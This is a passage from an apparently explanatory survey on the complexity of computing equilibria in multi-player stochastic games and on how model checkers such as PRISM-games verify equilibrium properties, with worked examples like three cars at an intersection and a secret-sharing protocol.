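Asadi and colleagues prove the result for five players using a game that contains a chain of n gadgets. One player must get a payoff of 1, so nobody can carry out certain threats to leave. In the i-th gadget, these threats still force another player to randomise between two continuations, worth αᵢ and (αᵢ₋₁)² to that player, so the two values must be equal. Since α₀ = 1/2, αₙ must be 1/2^(2ⁿ). After ten gadgets, the equilibrium contains a probability with more than 300 zeros after the decimal point.

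A certificate can't represent such a number as an ordinary fraction, but this doesn't prove that the problem is ∃R-hard for five players. The problem's exact complexity for three to six players is unknown.

### Discounted games

In the discounted games studied here, players also collect rewards during play. A stationary equilibrium always exists, so the task is to compute one. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, showed that this task is PPAD-complete for two players who take turns.

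In the standard PPAD problem, a short program describes a graph that may be exponentially large. Every node has at most one incoming and one outgoing arrow. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the given path can't return to an earlier node and so must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for PPAD-complete problems.

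Hansen and Nie use an equivalent definition of PPAD found by Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis. PPAD consists of the problems that reduce to finding a fixed point, a solution of x = F(x), where F uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication by constants, maximum and minimum. Such a function is made of linear pieces and has a fixed point with rational coordinates. The class FIXP also allows F to multiply and divide unknowns by each other, so the fixed points can be irrational.

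An equilibrium seems to need multiplication, because Player 2's expected payoff at Player 1's node is a sum of Player 1's probabilities times Player 2's payoffs at the next nodes. Hansen and Nie avoid these products by searching for the payoffs and leaving out the probabilities:

1. At Player 1's node, Player 1's payoff is the maximum over the arrows.
2. Player 2's payoff there can be any number between the lowest and highest that Player 1's best arrows give Player 2.
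3. The same rules apply with the roles swapped at Player 2's nodes.
4. A fixed point of these rules gives payoffs that belong to some equilibrium, and linear programming then finds the probabilities.

Suppose that two arrows are equally good for Player 1 and give Player 2 payoffs of 0.2 and 0.8. By mixing them, Player 1 can give Player 2 any payoff from 0.2 to 0.8. For example, using each arrow half the time gives Player 2 0.5. If the same arrows give a third player 0.9 and 0.1, that player must then get 0.5 as well. The two payoffs can no longer be chosen separately, and the rules that link them contain products again.

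Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang had already proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-hard. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), they also proved that it is hard to compute a kind of stationary equilibrium in which players coordinate through shared random signals, although one version of that result depends on an unproved conjecture. In one-shot games, such coordination makes equilibria easy to compute.

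With three players, the only stationary equilibrium of a discounted game may be irrational. Hansen and Nie construct a game that resembles the three-player cycle game, with a discount that halves rewards at each step. The players take turns to stop or pass the token on. In terms of its value at the time of the decision, a player gets 1 by stopping, H if the next player stops and L if the player after that does. In equilibrium all three pass with the same probability x, which makes them indifferent:

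1 = (1 − x)H + x(1 − x)L + x²/8.

The last term is the value of stopping after the token has gone all the way round, when three halvings have reduced 1 to 1/8. For any whole number a ≥ 1, Hansen and Nie choose H = 162a/7 − 13 and L = 22 − 162a/7, so that the solution contains √a. For a = 2, H is about 33.3, L is about −24.3, and x is about 0.9185. Since √2 is irrational and PPAD problems have rational solutions, the three-player problem can't be in PPAD.

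With a fourth player, these games can encode SQRTSUM, which asks whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ is at most t. Player 4 chooses between a fixed reward and a chance node that leads to one of n three-player games, one for each aᵢ. In these games, the reward to Player 4 depends on which of the others stops, so Player 4's expected payoff in the i-th game is a rational number plus a rational multiple of √aᵢ. Hansen and Nie choose the chance probabilities so that every root has the same weight in Player 4's overall expected payoff, and the fixed reward so that the chance node is better exactly when the sum of the roots exceeds t. An algorithm can check beforehand whether the sum equals t. If it doesn't, Player 4's choice in any stationary equilibrium shows whether the sum is above or below t.

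## Does an approximate answer make the problem easier?

In the 28-node game for x₁²/2 − x₂², every stationary equilibrium that meets the payoff demands contains the probability 2 − √2. Rounding it to 0.586 breaks the equilibrium, but only because Player 7 could then gain about 0.00002 by changing strategy. If gains that small don't matter, an ε-equilibrium is good enough. Finding one within given payoff bounds is easier but still NP-hard.

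### The approximate problem

Asadi and colleagues define the problem for stationary strategies. The input is a game, a lower and an upper bound on each player's payoff, and a tolerance ε. The correct answers are:

- **yes**, if an exact stationary equilibrium meets the bounds;
- **no**, if no stationary ε-equilibrium meets the bounds, even after we loosen each of them by ε;
- **either yes or no**, in all other cases.

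In the five-node game, Player 1 can always stop and get 1/2, so no equilibrium meets bounds that require Player 1 to get at most 0.495 and Player 2 to get 1. But if ε = 0.01, Player 1 can pass and Player 2 can choose (1, 1) with probability 0.495. Player 1 could gain only 0.005 by stopping, so this is an ε-equilibrium, and yes and no are both correct answers. If ε = 0.001, the answer must be no, because Player 1 gets at most 0.496 even under the loosened bound and could gain at least 0.004 by stopping, which is more than ε.

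An algorithm for the exact problem also solves the approximate problem, which is therefore also in ∃R. The approximate problem is easier because an algorithm never has to distinguish solutions from candidates that narrowly fail, which is the difficulty in SQRTSUM.

### Guessing a profile and checking it

The obvious method is to guess a stationary profile and check it, which requires a profile with a short description. Asadi and colleagues show in four steps that such a profile exists and how to check it.

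1. **Limit how small the probabilities can be.** For each arrow in use, they add an unknown g to the polynomial system for stationary equilibria, with the equation g · p = 1. A theorem of Saugata Basu, Richard Pollack and Marie-Françoise Roy limits how large the numbers in a solution need to be. If g need not be too large, p need not be too small. So if any equilibrium meets the bounds, there is one whose positive probabilities are all at least 1/2^(τ · 2^(cAm)), where A is the number of arrows, m the number of players, τ the length of the longest coefficient and c a constant.
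2. **Store them as floating-point numbers.** A floating-point number is a whole number of limited length times a power of 2, and only the exponent has to be written out. As an ordinary fraction, 1/2^1024 has a denominator with 1,025 binary digits, but the exponent 1,024 has only 11.
3. **Round the probabilities.** Rounding changes each probability by a small percentage of itself, so no positive probability becomes 0. By a theorem of Eilon Solan, if every probability in a Markov chain with n nodes changes by at most a fraction δ, the chance of reaching a given set of terminals changes by at most 4nδ. Rounding to ℓ binary digits turns the exact equilibrium into an ε-equilibrium with ε = 32n²/2^ℓ, so each extra digit halves the error.
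4. **Check the guess.** The payoffs of a floating-point profile can be approximated in polynomial time. The algorithm must then make sure that no player can gain more than the tolerance by deviating. It considers one player at a time and asks whether some positional deviation gains too much. This is an NP question, because a positional deviation is short and its payoff is easy to approximate.

Step 3 works because it limits relative rather than absolute errors. Suppose two players pass a token back and forth, and each ends the play with probability one in a million on their turn. Each then ends about half of the plays. An absolute error of one in a million could reduce the first player's probability to 0, and the second player would then end every play. A relative error of 1% in each probability changes the shares by only about half a percentage point.

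Step 4 uses an NP oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. Linear programming would work for ordinary fractions, but writing these tiny probabilities out in full could take exponentially many digits.

This places the search for a suitable ε-equilibrium in the class FNP with an NP oracle. FNP, the search version of NP, consists of problems whose solutions are short and quick to check, and the oracle helps with the checking. The yes-or-no version of the problem is in NP with an NP oracle, the level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. The polynomial hierarchy lies inside PSPACE, where Canny's algorithm places the exact problem. Asadi and colleagues note that the same method works when players move simultaneously or receive average rewards.

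### Still NP-hard for two players

The approximate problem is NP-hard even with two players. Asadi and colleagues presented a proof at a conference in 2025 that used a player for each variable of a logical formula, and a later version of their paper reduced the number of players to two.

The newer proof adapts Ummels and Wojtczak's reduction, in which Player 0 must get 1 and Player 1 must get 1/2. Each variable and each negation again has its own node, where Player 1 can either end the game with rewards (1, 0) or pass the token to Player 0, who chooses between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Let β be the probability that Player 1 passes and γ the probability that Player 0 chooses (1, 1).

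- Player 0 loses with probability β(1 − γ), which must be close to 0.
- Player 1 could gain γ(1 − β) by always passing, which must also be close to 0.

Both products are small only if β and γ are both close to 0 or both close to 1. Player 1's payoff at the node is therefore nearly 0 (false) or nearly 1 (true), even though neither player has to play exactly.

The rest of the proof still requires a very small ε. It recovers the truth values from Player 1's total payoff, in which each variable counts half as much as the one before, so the errors must be smaller than the last variable's contribution. With 20 variables, the proof uses an ε below one in a billion. Such an ε can still be written briefly in the input. The proof shows that the problem is hard when ε shrinks exponentially as the formula grows, but not that it is hard for a tolerance of 1%.

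For discounted games, where a stationary equilibrium always exists, Hansen and Nie prove that finding a stationary ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for a specific small constant ε.

### Five players who force repeated squaring

The tiny probabilities in step 1 can be unavoidable in exact equilibria. Asadi and colleagues prove this with a five-player game in which Player 1 must get a payoff of 1.

The game has nodes r₀, r₁, …, rₙ. At rᵢ, Players 2 and 4 each get 1 with probability αᵢ, and Player 5 gets 1 otherwise. Player 3 gets an amount B, minus 1 if Players 2 and 4 get 1, and B drops by 1 from each node to the next. Chance makes the choice at r₀, with α₀ = 1/2, and Player 1 makes it at the other nodes.

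The game starts at a chance node that picks one of n gadgets with equal probability. Gadget i works as follows:

1. Player 3 can leave for B + 1/8. If Player 3 stays, Player 5 can leave for 11/8.
2. If both stay, Player 4 chooses between a copying branch and a squaring branch.
3. In the copying branch, Players 2 and 3 can each leave to rᵢ. If both stay, Player 1 chooses between two terminals.
4. In the squaring branch, Players 2 and 3 can each leave to rᵢ₋₁. If both stay, Player 1 stops or continues. If Player 1 continues, Players 4 and 5 can each leave to rᵢ₋₁, and if they stay, Player 1 chooses between two more terminals.

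Player 1 gets 1 if nobody leaves and 0 otherwise, so nobody may ever leave. Opposing threats then fix Player 1's probabilities, as in Hansen and Sølvsten's multiplication game. The other players' rewards are:

| Branch | Player 1's choice | Probability within the branch | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copying | first terminal | αᵢ | 1 | B − 1 | 1 | 2 |
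| copying | second terminal | 1 − αᵢ | 0 | B | 0 | 2 |
| squaring | stop | 1 − αᵢ₋₁ | 0 | B + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| squaring | continue, then first terminal | αᵢ₋₁² | 1 | B | 1 | 0 |
| squaring | continue, then second terminal | αᵢ₋₁(1 − αᵢ₋₁) | 1 | B | 0 | 1 |

If Player 4 always chose the copying branch, Player 3 would get at most B and would leave to get B + 1/8. If Player 4 always chose the squaring branch, Player 5 would get at most 1 and would leave to get 11/8. Player 4 must therefore use both branches, and in an exact equilibrium they must give Player 4 the same payoff. The copying branch gives αᵢ and the squaring branch gives αᵢ₋₁², so αᵢ = αᵢ₋₁².

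The probability starts at α₀ = 1/2 and each gadget squares it, so αₙ = 1/2^(2ⁿ). An equilibrium of this kind exists, for example one in which Player 4 uses each branch half the time.

| Gadgets | Smallest forced probability | Binary digits in its denominator | Binary digits in its floating-point exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/256 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/65,536 | 17 | 5 |
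| 5 | 1/4,294,967,296 | 33 | 6 |

### How an ε-equilibrium avoids the tiny numbers

Suppose the game has five gadgets and ε is 0.01. Player 1 can keep α₁ = 1/4 and replace α₂ through α₅ with 0 wherever they occur. Only Player 4 can then gain by deviating, and only in the second gadget, where the copying branch gives a payoff of 0 and the squaring branch gives (1/4)² = 1/16. If Player 4 uses each branch half the time, switching to always choosing the squaring branch would raise its payoff in that gadget by 1/32. The token reaches that gadget with probability 1/5, so the overall gain is 1/160, which is less than 0.01.

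This profile is an ε-equilibrium, Player 1 still gets exactly 1, and every positive probability the players use is at least 1/4. For a smaller ε, Player 1 would only need to keep a few more squares.

Asadi and colleagues conjecture that whenever a stationary ε-equilibrium meets the bounds, there is also one whose probabilities are fractions of polynomial length. If they are right, an algorithm could guess that profile and check it by linear programming without an oracle. The approximate problem would then be in NP and therefore NP-complete.

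The same conjecture would be false for games with simultaneous moves. Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen, Michal Koucký and Peter Bro Miltersen showed that two opponents in such a game may need double-exponentially small probabilities even to play approximately optimally.

### Certificates in place of the oracle

It may also be possible to prove membership in NP without the conjecture. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study two opponents who move simultaneously. The standard method for approximating what each of them can guarantee was to guess a floating-point strategy and check it with an NP oracle. Asadi and Chatterjee remove the oracle by also guessing, for each node, an upper bound on what the opponent can achieve from there.

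These numbers work like the unknowns b in the polynomial system for stationary equilibria. After adding a discount factor extremely close to 1, we can check them in one pass over the moves.

The difficulty is keeping the numbers short. For example, 1/2 − 2^(−2ⁿ) is the difference of two short floating-point numbers, but it has 2ⁿ − 1 binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee therefore write numbers as sums and differences of a few powers of 2, which can be added, multiplied and compared exactly in polynomial time. The opponent's true best payoffs may not have a short form even in this notation, but they prove that there are always slightly higher numbers that do and that still pass every check.

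Asadi and Chatterjee state that their techniques also apply to approximate stationary equilibria with payoff constraints. If the certificates replace the oracle there as well, the approximate problem is NP-complete whether or not the conjecture is true.

### Players with unlimited memory

If players may remember the past, the exact problem is undecidable, even for games that end with probability 1 whatever the players do. In July 2026, Henzinger and Thejaswini showed that the approximate problem is decidable for these games, with any number of players, unlimited memory and simultaneous moves.

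The ten-player game that simulates a two-counter machine shows why allowing a tolerance ε makes the problem easier. Each round ends the game with probability at least 1/2, so fewer than one play in a thousand lasts more than ten rounds. If the machine halts after a thousand steps, no exact equilibrium lets Player 0 win with certainty. But the players can follow the machine until it halts, and Player 0 then loses with a probability far below any practical ε. With the tolerance, "yes" and "no" are both correct answers in this case, so an algorithm doesn't have to find out whether the machine ever halts.

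The general argument uses the same idea. Let N be the number of nonterminal nodes and p the smallest positive probability of any chance move.

1. **Limit the length of play.** Even if all the players cooperate to keep the game going, it ends within N moves with probability at least p^N, wherever the token is. Otherwise, they could keep it going forever with positive probability. The chance that play lasts longer than kN moves is therefore at most (1 − p^N)^k.
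2. **Cut the equilibrium short.** The players follow an exact equilibrium for kN moves and then switch to arbitrary stationary strategies. If k is large enough, play rarely gets that far, so the switch barely changes anybody's payoff or what anybody could gain by deviating. The result is an ε-equilibrium.
3. **Keep two numbers for each player.** There are too many possible histories to list a strategy for each. The algorithm records only each player's expected payoff and the best payoff that player could get by deviating. These numbers are enough to tell whether a profile is an ε-equilibrium within the bounds.
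4. **Work backwards.** The algorithm first finds which lists of numbers stationary strategies can produce from each node. It then adds one move at a time. It considers all the ways in which the players could randomise at a node, combined with any lists already found for the nodes that may come next. To keep the collection finite, it rounds the lists to a grid fine enough to keep the total error within the tolerance.
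5. **Look for a suitable list.** The answer is yes if some list at the initial node meets the bounds and no player's best deviation is worth much more than their payoff.

With N = 10, p = 1/2, rewards between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the algorithm looks about 68,000 moves ahead. In general, the number of moves grows exponentially with the size of the game, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of players. The running time is exponential in the size of the game but polynomial in the number of digits of ε.

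Step 4 relies on the players' memory. They can continue differently after each history, so the algorithm can combine the lists freely. A stationary profile has to use the same probabilities each time the token returns to a node, and the lists don't record which probabilities produced them.

Henzinger and Thejaswini also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, even if players take turns. They start from formulas that alternate between "there is an x" and "for every y". A player called Eve sets the "there is" variables, and coin tosses set the "for every" variables. Each variable and each negated variable has its own player, who can end the game as soon as Eve or a coin toss makes it true. Eve then loses and everybody else wins.

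At the end, chance picks a clause of the formula and Eve names a statement in it as true. The player of the opposite statement gets 0. If the named statement is false, that player could have ended the game earlier and would have gained by doing so. If it is true, that player never had the chance. So Eve can win with certainty in an equilibrium only by remembering the values of the variables and always naming a true statement, which is possible exactly when the formula is true.

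ε must shrink exponentially with the number of variables, as in the NP-hardness proof for stationary strategies. The exact complexity lies between PSPACE and exponential time. If a game may go on forever, it is not known whether the approximate problem is decidable.

### Players who look only at the best or worst outcome

Another way to avoid undecidability is to keep equilibria exact but change what the players want. *Finding equilibria* compares a sure dollar with a lottery ticket that pays $40 with probability 1/40. Both have an expected value of $1, but people who urgently need a dollar would take the sure one, and gamblers would take the ticket.

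The entropic risk measure, which is common in finance, expresses such attitudes with a parameter ρ. It values a random reward X at

−(1/ρ) · ln E[e^(−ρX)],

where E stands for the expected value. As ρ approaches 0, this approaches the ordinary expected value. A cautious player with ρ = 1 values the ticket at about 2.5 cents, and a gambler with ρ = −1 values it at about $36.31. *Finding equilibria* shows that in the limits of large positive and large negative ρ, only one outcome matters. An extreme pessimist values the ticket at $0, the worst outcome with positive probability, and an extreme optimist values it at $40, the best.

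In an extreme risk-sensitive equilibrium, every player is either an optimist or a pessimist, and no player can raise their own valuation by changing strategy. If no reward is negative, a stationary equilibrium of this kind always exists, and an algorithm finds one in polynomial time. For example, the three-player cycle game has no stationary Nash equilibrium, but it has an extreme risk-sensitive one in which all three players always leave. Each of the three endings then has probability 1/3. An optimist values this at 1, the highest reward in the game. A pessimist values it at 0 and can't do better, because the token may start with the player whose leaving gives them 0, and that player leaves immediately.

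The existence problem with payoff bounds is NP-complete for both stationary and unrestricted strategies. Henzinger and Thejaswini prove the same result for simultaneous-move games that are certain to end.

The problem is in NP because the players never need much memory. Suppose two pessimists pass a token back and forth, and whoever leaves gets 1 while the other gets 2. Both can value the game at exactly 1 only if each of them sometimes leaves. If Player 1 tossed a private coin to decide who should leave, Player 1 could ignore the coin and always wait for Player 2. If a chance node instead gives the token to one of them first, both can see who has to leave. If that player refuses, the other can punish them by never leaving either.

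A single bad ending keeps a pessimist's valuation low if it has positive probability and the pessimist can't avoid it. The players need to remember only which of them still depend on the current route for such an ending, or who has deviated. When the route splits at a chance node, each player needs such an ending on only one branch, so few different groups of dependent players occur. In a turn-based game with n nodes and p players, 3np − 2n + p + 1 memory states are enough, which is 370 for 28 nodes and five players. An algorithm can guess a profile of this size and check it quickly, because the check depends only on which arrows have positive probability, not on their exact probabilities.

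This is useful when a designer doesn't know the exact chance probabilities. *Finding equilibria* suggests extreme pessimists as models of safety-critical components, for which any chance of failure is unacceptable. Extreme optimists could represent hackers who can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

The drawback is that players ignore how likely each outcome is. An extreme pessimist prefers a sure dollar to a lottery that pays a million dollars 999,999 times out of a million and otherwise nothing. A pessimist also has no reason to reduce the risk of failure from 99% to 1% if it can't be reduced to zero. In the cycle game in which everyone leaves, Player 1 could raise their expected payoff from 4/9 to 2/3 by passing the token on. But the worst possible payoff would still be 0, so a pessimist would see no benefit. As in Nash equilibria, players can also still make threats that they would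 have no interest in carrying out.

Henzinger and Thejaswini propose a less extreme measure, the value at risk, under which players ignore bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen threshold. They leave open whether the problem with payoff bounds is decidable under this measure.

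## How does formal verification use equilibria, and what do its tools compute?

Formal verification checks whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a property written in a formal language. A model checker is a program that does this automatically. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car whose control software must be able to stop the car safely with probability at least 0.99, whatever other road users do.

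The classical approach treats everything outside the system as one opponent, hence the words "whatever other road users do." Rational verification instead assumes that every agent pursues its own goal. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) defines rational verification as checking whether a property holds in some, or in every, run of the system that a Nash equilibrium produces.

### Three cars at an intersection

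The two approaches can produce different results for the same system. In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022), three cars reach an intersection together, and each either proceeds or yields. Car 2's route crosses those of Cars 1 and 3, which don't cross each other.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Payoffs |
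|---|---|---|---|
| proceeds | proceeds | proceeds | (−1000, −1000, −100) |
| proceeds | proceeds | yields | (−1000, −100, −5) |
| proceeds | yields | proceeds | (5, −5, 5) |
| proceeds | yields | yields | (5, −5, −5) |
| yields | proceeds | proceeds | (−5, −1000, −100) |
| yields | proceeds | yields | (−5, 5, −5) |
| yields | yields | proceeds | (−5, −5, 5) |
| yields | yields | yields | (−10, −10, −10) |

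If Car 1 treats the others as enemies, it can't count on crossing at all, because Car 2 might always proceed. But Car 2 would then lose at least 100 in a crash that it could avoid by yielding, at a cost of 5. The game has three Nash equilibria:

- Cars 1 and 3 proceed and Car 2 yields.
- Car 2 proceeds and Cars 1 and 3 yield.
- Car 1 yields, Car 2 yields with probability 0.864 and Car 3 yields with probability 0.985. Cars 2 and 3 then collide about once in 500 times.

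| Property | Car 1 can guarantee it against enemies | True in some equilibrium | True in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 crosses safely for certain | no | yes | no |
| An accident is impossible | no | yes | no |
| An accident has probability at most 1% | no | yes | yes |

The third property fails under the classical method because Car 1 can't stop Cars 2 and 3 from colliding with each other, but it holds under rational verification because neither Car 2 nor Car 3 wants a collision.

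This verdict is only as reliable as the payoffs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also consider a reckless Car 2 that loses only 4.5 when all three cars proceed. The first profile is then no longer an equilibrium, because Car 2 loses less by proceeding than the 5 it loses by yielding.

Any property also holds in every equilibrium when there are none, as with the stationary equilibria of the three-player cycle game. Brice studies a version of rational verification that fixes one agent's strategy and lets the others respond. Where an exactly rational response may not exist, Brice requires the property to hold against every response that is as rational as possible, defined using ε-equilibria. For games with long-run average payoffs, this problem is as hard as any that a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can solve.

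### From goals to payoffs

The payoff-demand problem becomes a verification problem if each player receives 1 at terminals where their goal is met and 0 elsewhere, because expected payoffs are then probabilities of success. For example, the demands (0.9, 0.5) require the first player to succeed with probability at least 0.9 and the second with probability at least 0.5.

Some goals depend on the route, such as delivering a parcel before returning to the charger. The model then needs several copies of each node to record whether the robot has already delivered the parcel.

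A property of the whole system can have its own player, a spectator who never moves and receives 1 exactly when the property holds. Player 8 in one of Hansen and Sølvsten's games has this role. The two questions of rational verification then translate as follows:

- **Does the property hold with probability at least 0.99 in some equilibrium?** This is the constrained existence problem with a demand of 0.99 for the spectator.
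- **Does it hold with probability at least 0.99 in every equilibrium?** The answer is no exactly when some equilibrium gives the spectator less than 0.99. This is a constrained existence problem with an upper bound.

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) uses payoff bounds in a similar way for games without chance and with long-run average payoffs. The method sets a threshold for each player and deletes the moves that would let a player gain more than their threshold by deviating. Without chance, a pure profile produces only one path, so the method then searches for a path that satisfies the property and gives every player at least their threshold. If the property is written in linear temporal logic, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

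### How PRISM-games expresses equilibrium properties

Several tools, including EVE and PRALINE, analyse equilibria in games without chance. PRISM-games also handles chance. It extends PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems first released in 2001, and has supported equilibria since version 3.0 in 2020. It models concurrent games with chance, which include turn-based games as a special case.

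Users write properties in a logic called rPATL. PRISM's *Property Specification* gives this example of the classical kind:

`<<1>> P>=0.84 [ F<=3 c=2 ]`

It means that Player 1 can make sure, whatever the others do, that the variable c equals 2 within three steps with probability at least 0.84. F stands for "eventually". An equilibrium property has a colon between the players or coalitions:

`<<p1:p2>> >=1.5 ( P[ F "goal1" ] + P[ F "goal2" ] )`

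This formula means that the two players have an equilibrium in which their probabilities of success add up to at least 1.5. The bound applies to the sum, so the logic can't express a separate requirement for each player. Probabilities of 1 and 0.5 satisfy the formula, and so do 0.75 and 0.75. Only the largest possible bound, which is 2 for two players, determines both probabilities.

By default, the tool looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the highest total payoff, known as a social-welfare equilibrium. For the three cars, this is the one in which Cars 1 and 3 proceed. Version 3.2, released in 2023, added two options:

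- **Fairness** selects the equilibrium with the smallest difference between the players' payoffs. For the cars, it selects the third equilibrium, in which every car expects to lose between 9 and 10.
- **Correlated equilibria** allow players to coordinate through a shared random signal, much like a traffic light. The fairest one lets Car 2 go half the time and Cars 1 and 3 go the other half, so each car's expected payoff is 0.

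### One small game at a time

PRISM-games solves a large game by working backwards through many small ones. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) describes two users who share a wireless channel, each with enough energy for one transmission. A user who transmits alone succeeds. Suppose there are two time slots, and each user succeeds with probability 1/2 if both transmit at once.

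1. **One slot left.** If neither has transmitted yet, each does better to transmit whatever the other does. Both transmit, so this position is worth 1/2 to each.
2. **Two slots left.** If exactly one user transmits now, the other can transmit alone in the last slot, and both succeed. If both transmit, each succeeds half the time. If both wait, they reach the position in step 1.

The payoffs with two slots left are therefore:

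| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 transmits** | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| **User 1 waits** | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |

This small game has three equilibria. In two of them, one of the users goes first. In the third, both toss a fair coin, and each gets a payoff of 3/4. The tool selects one of the first two because they have a higher total payoff.

If a property has no time limit, the tool uses value iteration, which repeats the backward step until the values converge. The result is approximate, and the strategies form an ε-equilibrium.

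Choosing the best total in each small game doesn't always give the best total overall. In Littman and colleagues' tree, for example, backward induction can miss the subgame-perfect equilibrium with rewards (1000, 4). The tool's procedure would return (2, 100), a total of 102 instead of 1004, so it would answer no to a query for a total of at least 1000 even though such an equilibrium exists. Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 overview that the equilibria computed this way are only locally optimal.

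### More than two players

With two players, the tool finds all the equilibria of each small game using Z3 or Yices, which are SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints. With three or more players, finding an equilibrium requires solving polynomial constraints.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use a method called support enumeration:

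1. Choose a set of actions for each player to use with positive probability. These sets together are called a support.
2. Require that all the actions a player uses give them the same payoff and that no unused action gives more.
3. Give Z3 20 milliseconds to show that these constraints have no solution.
4. Pass the remaining supports to IPOPT, a numerical optimiser, which looks for the solution with the highest total payoff.
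5. Keep the best equilibrium found over all supports.

In their three-player prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player can cooperate, defect or mix the two, so there are 27 supports. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, which rules out every support that includes cooperation and leaves only the one in which everyone defects.

The number of supports grows quickly. A game with three players and five actions each has 31³ = 29,791 supports. In a voting game of this size, Z3 ruled out 26,250 supports, found solutions for 155, and ran out of time on the other 3,386. IPOPT needed 336 seconds for those. In another game of the same size, Z3 left 15,512 supports undecided, and IPOPT took over an hour and a half. A model checker may have to solve a game like this many times for every state.

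### The assumptions and the strategies

For equilibrium properties without a time limit, PRISM-games requires each player's outcome to be settled eventually with probability 1, whatever the players do. The three-player cycle game doesn't meet this condition, because its players can pass the token forever. A graph algorithm can check the condition in advance. The method also assumes that players can see the current state and that the model gives every probability exactly.

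The resulting strategies can randomise and generally need memory, so they are not stationary. Strategies for properties with a time limit must track the remaining time. In the channel example, if User 1 goes first, User 2 waits with two slots left but would transmit with one slot left, even though the channel and both users are in the same state.

Strategies must also depend on which players have succeeded, failed or are still trying, because a player who has succeeded can still help or hinder the others. The algorithm stores separate values for each combination, and with m players there can be up to 3^m combinations, or 81 for four players. If there is no time limit, this is the only memory needed, so the strategies would be stationary in a larger game whose states also record who has succeeded or failed.

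For classical properties with no time limit, the tool's strategies against an enemy coalition are stationary. Henzinger and Thejaswini argue that requiring stationary strategies in general would be absurd for robots, because a robot would have to do the same thing every time it returned to a location.

### What the case studies showed

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the multi-player method on a 2.1 GHz processor, with 16 GB of memory for the tool. In the four models below, running time depends more on the number of players and actions than on the number of states. The last column gives the largest number of supports in any one state's small game.

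| Model | Players | Actions per player | States | Solution time | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing, one selfish agent | 3 | 2 for one agent, 1 for the others | 4,279 | 0.6 seconds | 3 |
| Secret sharing, three selfish agents | 3 | 2 | 17,017 | 96 seconds | 27 |
| Sending packets by a deadline | 4 | 2 | 1,472,612 | 14 minutes | 81 |
| Public good game, two months | 5 | 3 | 59,294 | 38 minutes | 16,807 |

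**Secret sharing.** In Halpern and Teague's 2004 protocol, three agents each hold a share of a secret and need all three shares to read it. Each wants to learn the secret and prefers that the others don't. In every round, each agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, and those who get heads are supposed to send their shares to the others. An agent who cheats by withholding their share learns the secret alone if both others send theirs. Otherwise, the others see that someone cheated, and the protocol ends.

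With the model's payoffs, a selfish agent cheats when α is at least 0.5 if the other two follow the protocol. This threshold agrees with Halpern and Teague's formula. If one of the others is unreliable, the threshold drops to 0.4. A smaller α makes cheating less attractive, but the agents need more rounds on average to share the secret.

In the ALOHA protocol, users share a channel, and a user whose packet fails waits for a random number of slots before trying again. If the others act as enemies, they deliberately cause collisions. If all users want to send their packets quickly, the equilibrium with the lowest total waiting time has them take turns, and a user who fails lets the others try first. The first user has the shortest expected wait and the last user the longest. With a shared random signal that decides who goes next, all users can have the same expected wait, and the total changes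 by less than 2%.

In the **public good game**, players invest none, half or all of their money in a common fund each month. The fund multiplies the total by f and divides it equally. With three players, the tool found that nobody invests if f is at most 2 and that everybody invests everything if f = 3. When f = 3, players get their own investment back in full, so they neither gain nor lose by investing. Every profile of the one-month game is therefore an equilibrium, although Kwiatkowska and colleagues list only two. The tool chooses full investment because it has the highest total payoff.

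### Recent versions and extensions

The newest release listed on the PRISM website, PRISM-games 3.2.2 from January 2026, added support for a shared file format for probabilistic models.

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) allows each probability in the model to lie anywhere in an interval instead of being known exactly. A robust equilibrium must be an equilibrium for every value in the intervals. Such a profile may not exist, even if the game has an equilibrium for each exact value. For example, suppose a player can take a sure payoff of 1/2 or a gamble that pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The gamble is worse than the sure payoff at 0.4 and better at 0.6, so no choice is best at both.

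The two-player algorithm that He and Parker implemented in PRISM-games adds a third player, called nature, who chooses the probabilities that make the two players' total payoff as low as possible.

*Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members must randomise independently. The standard method is limited because it treats a coalition as a single player who can randomise over joint actions, which two robots can do only if they share a source of randomness. The paper's implementation also builds on PRISM-games.

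The 2022 overview by Kwiatkowska and colleagues describes a prototype for analyzing systems in which neural networks interpret what the agents observe. In one model, two aircraft receive advice from a neural collision-avoidance system, and each pilot chooses how fast to climb or descend. In equilibrium, the aircraft reach a safe separation sooner than they would if each treated the other as an enemy. The analysis covers only a fixed number of steps.

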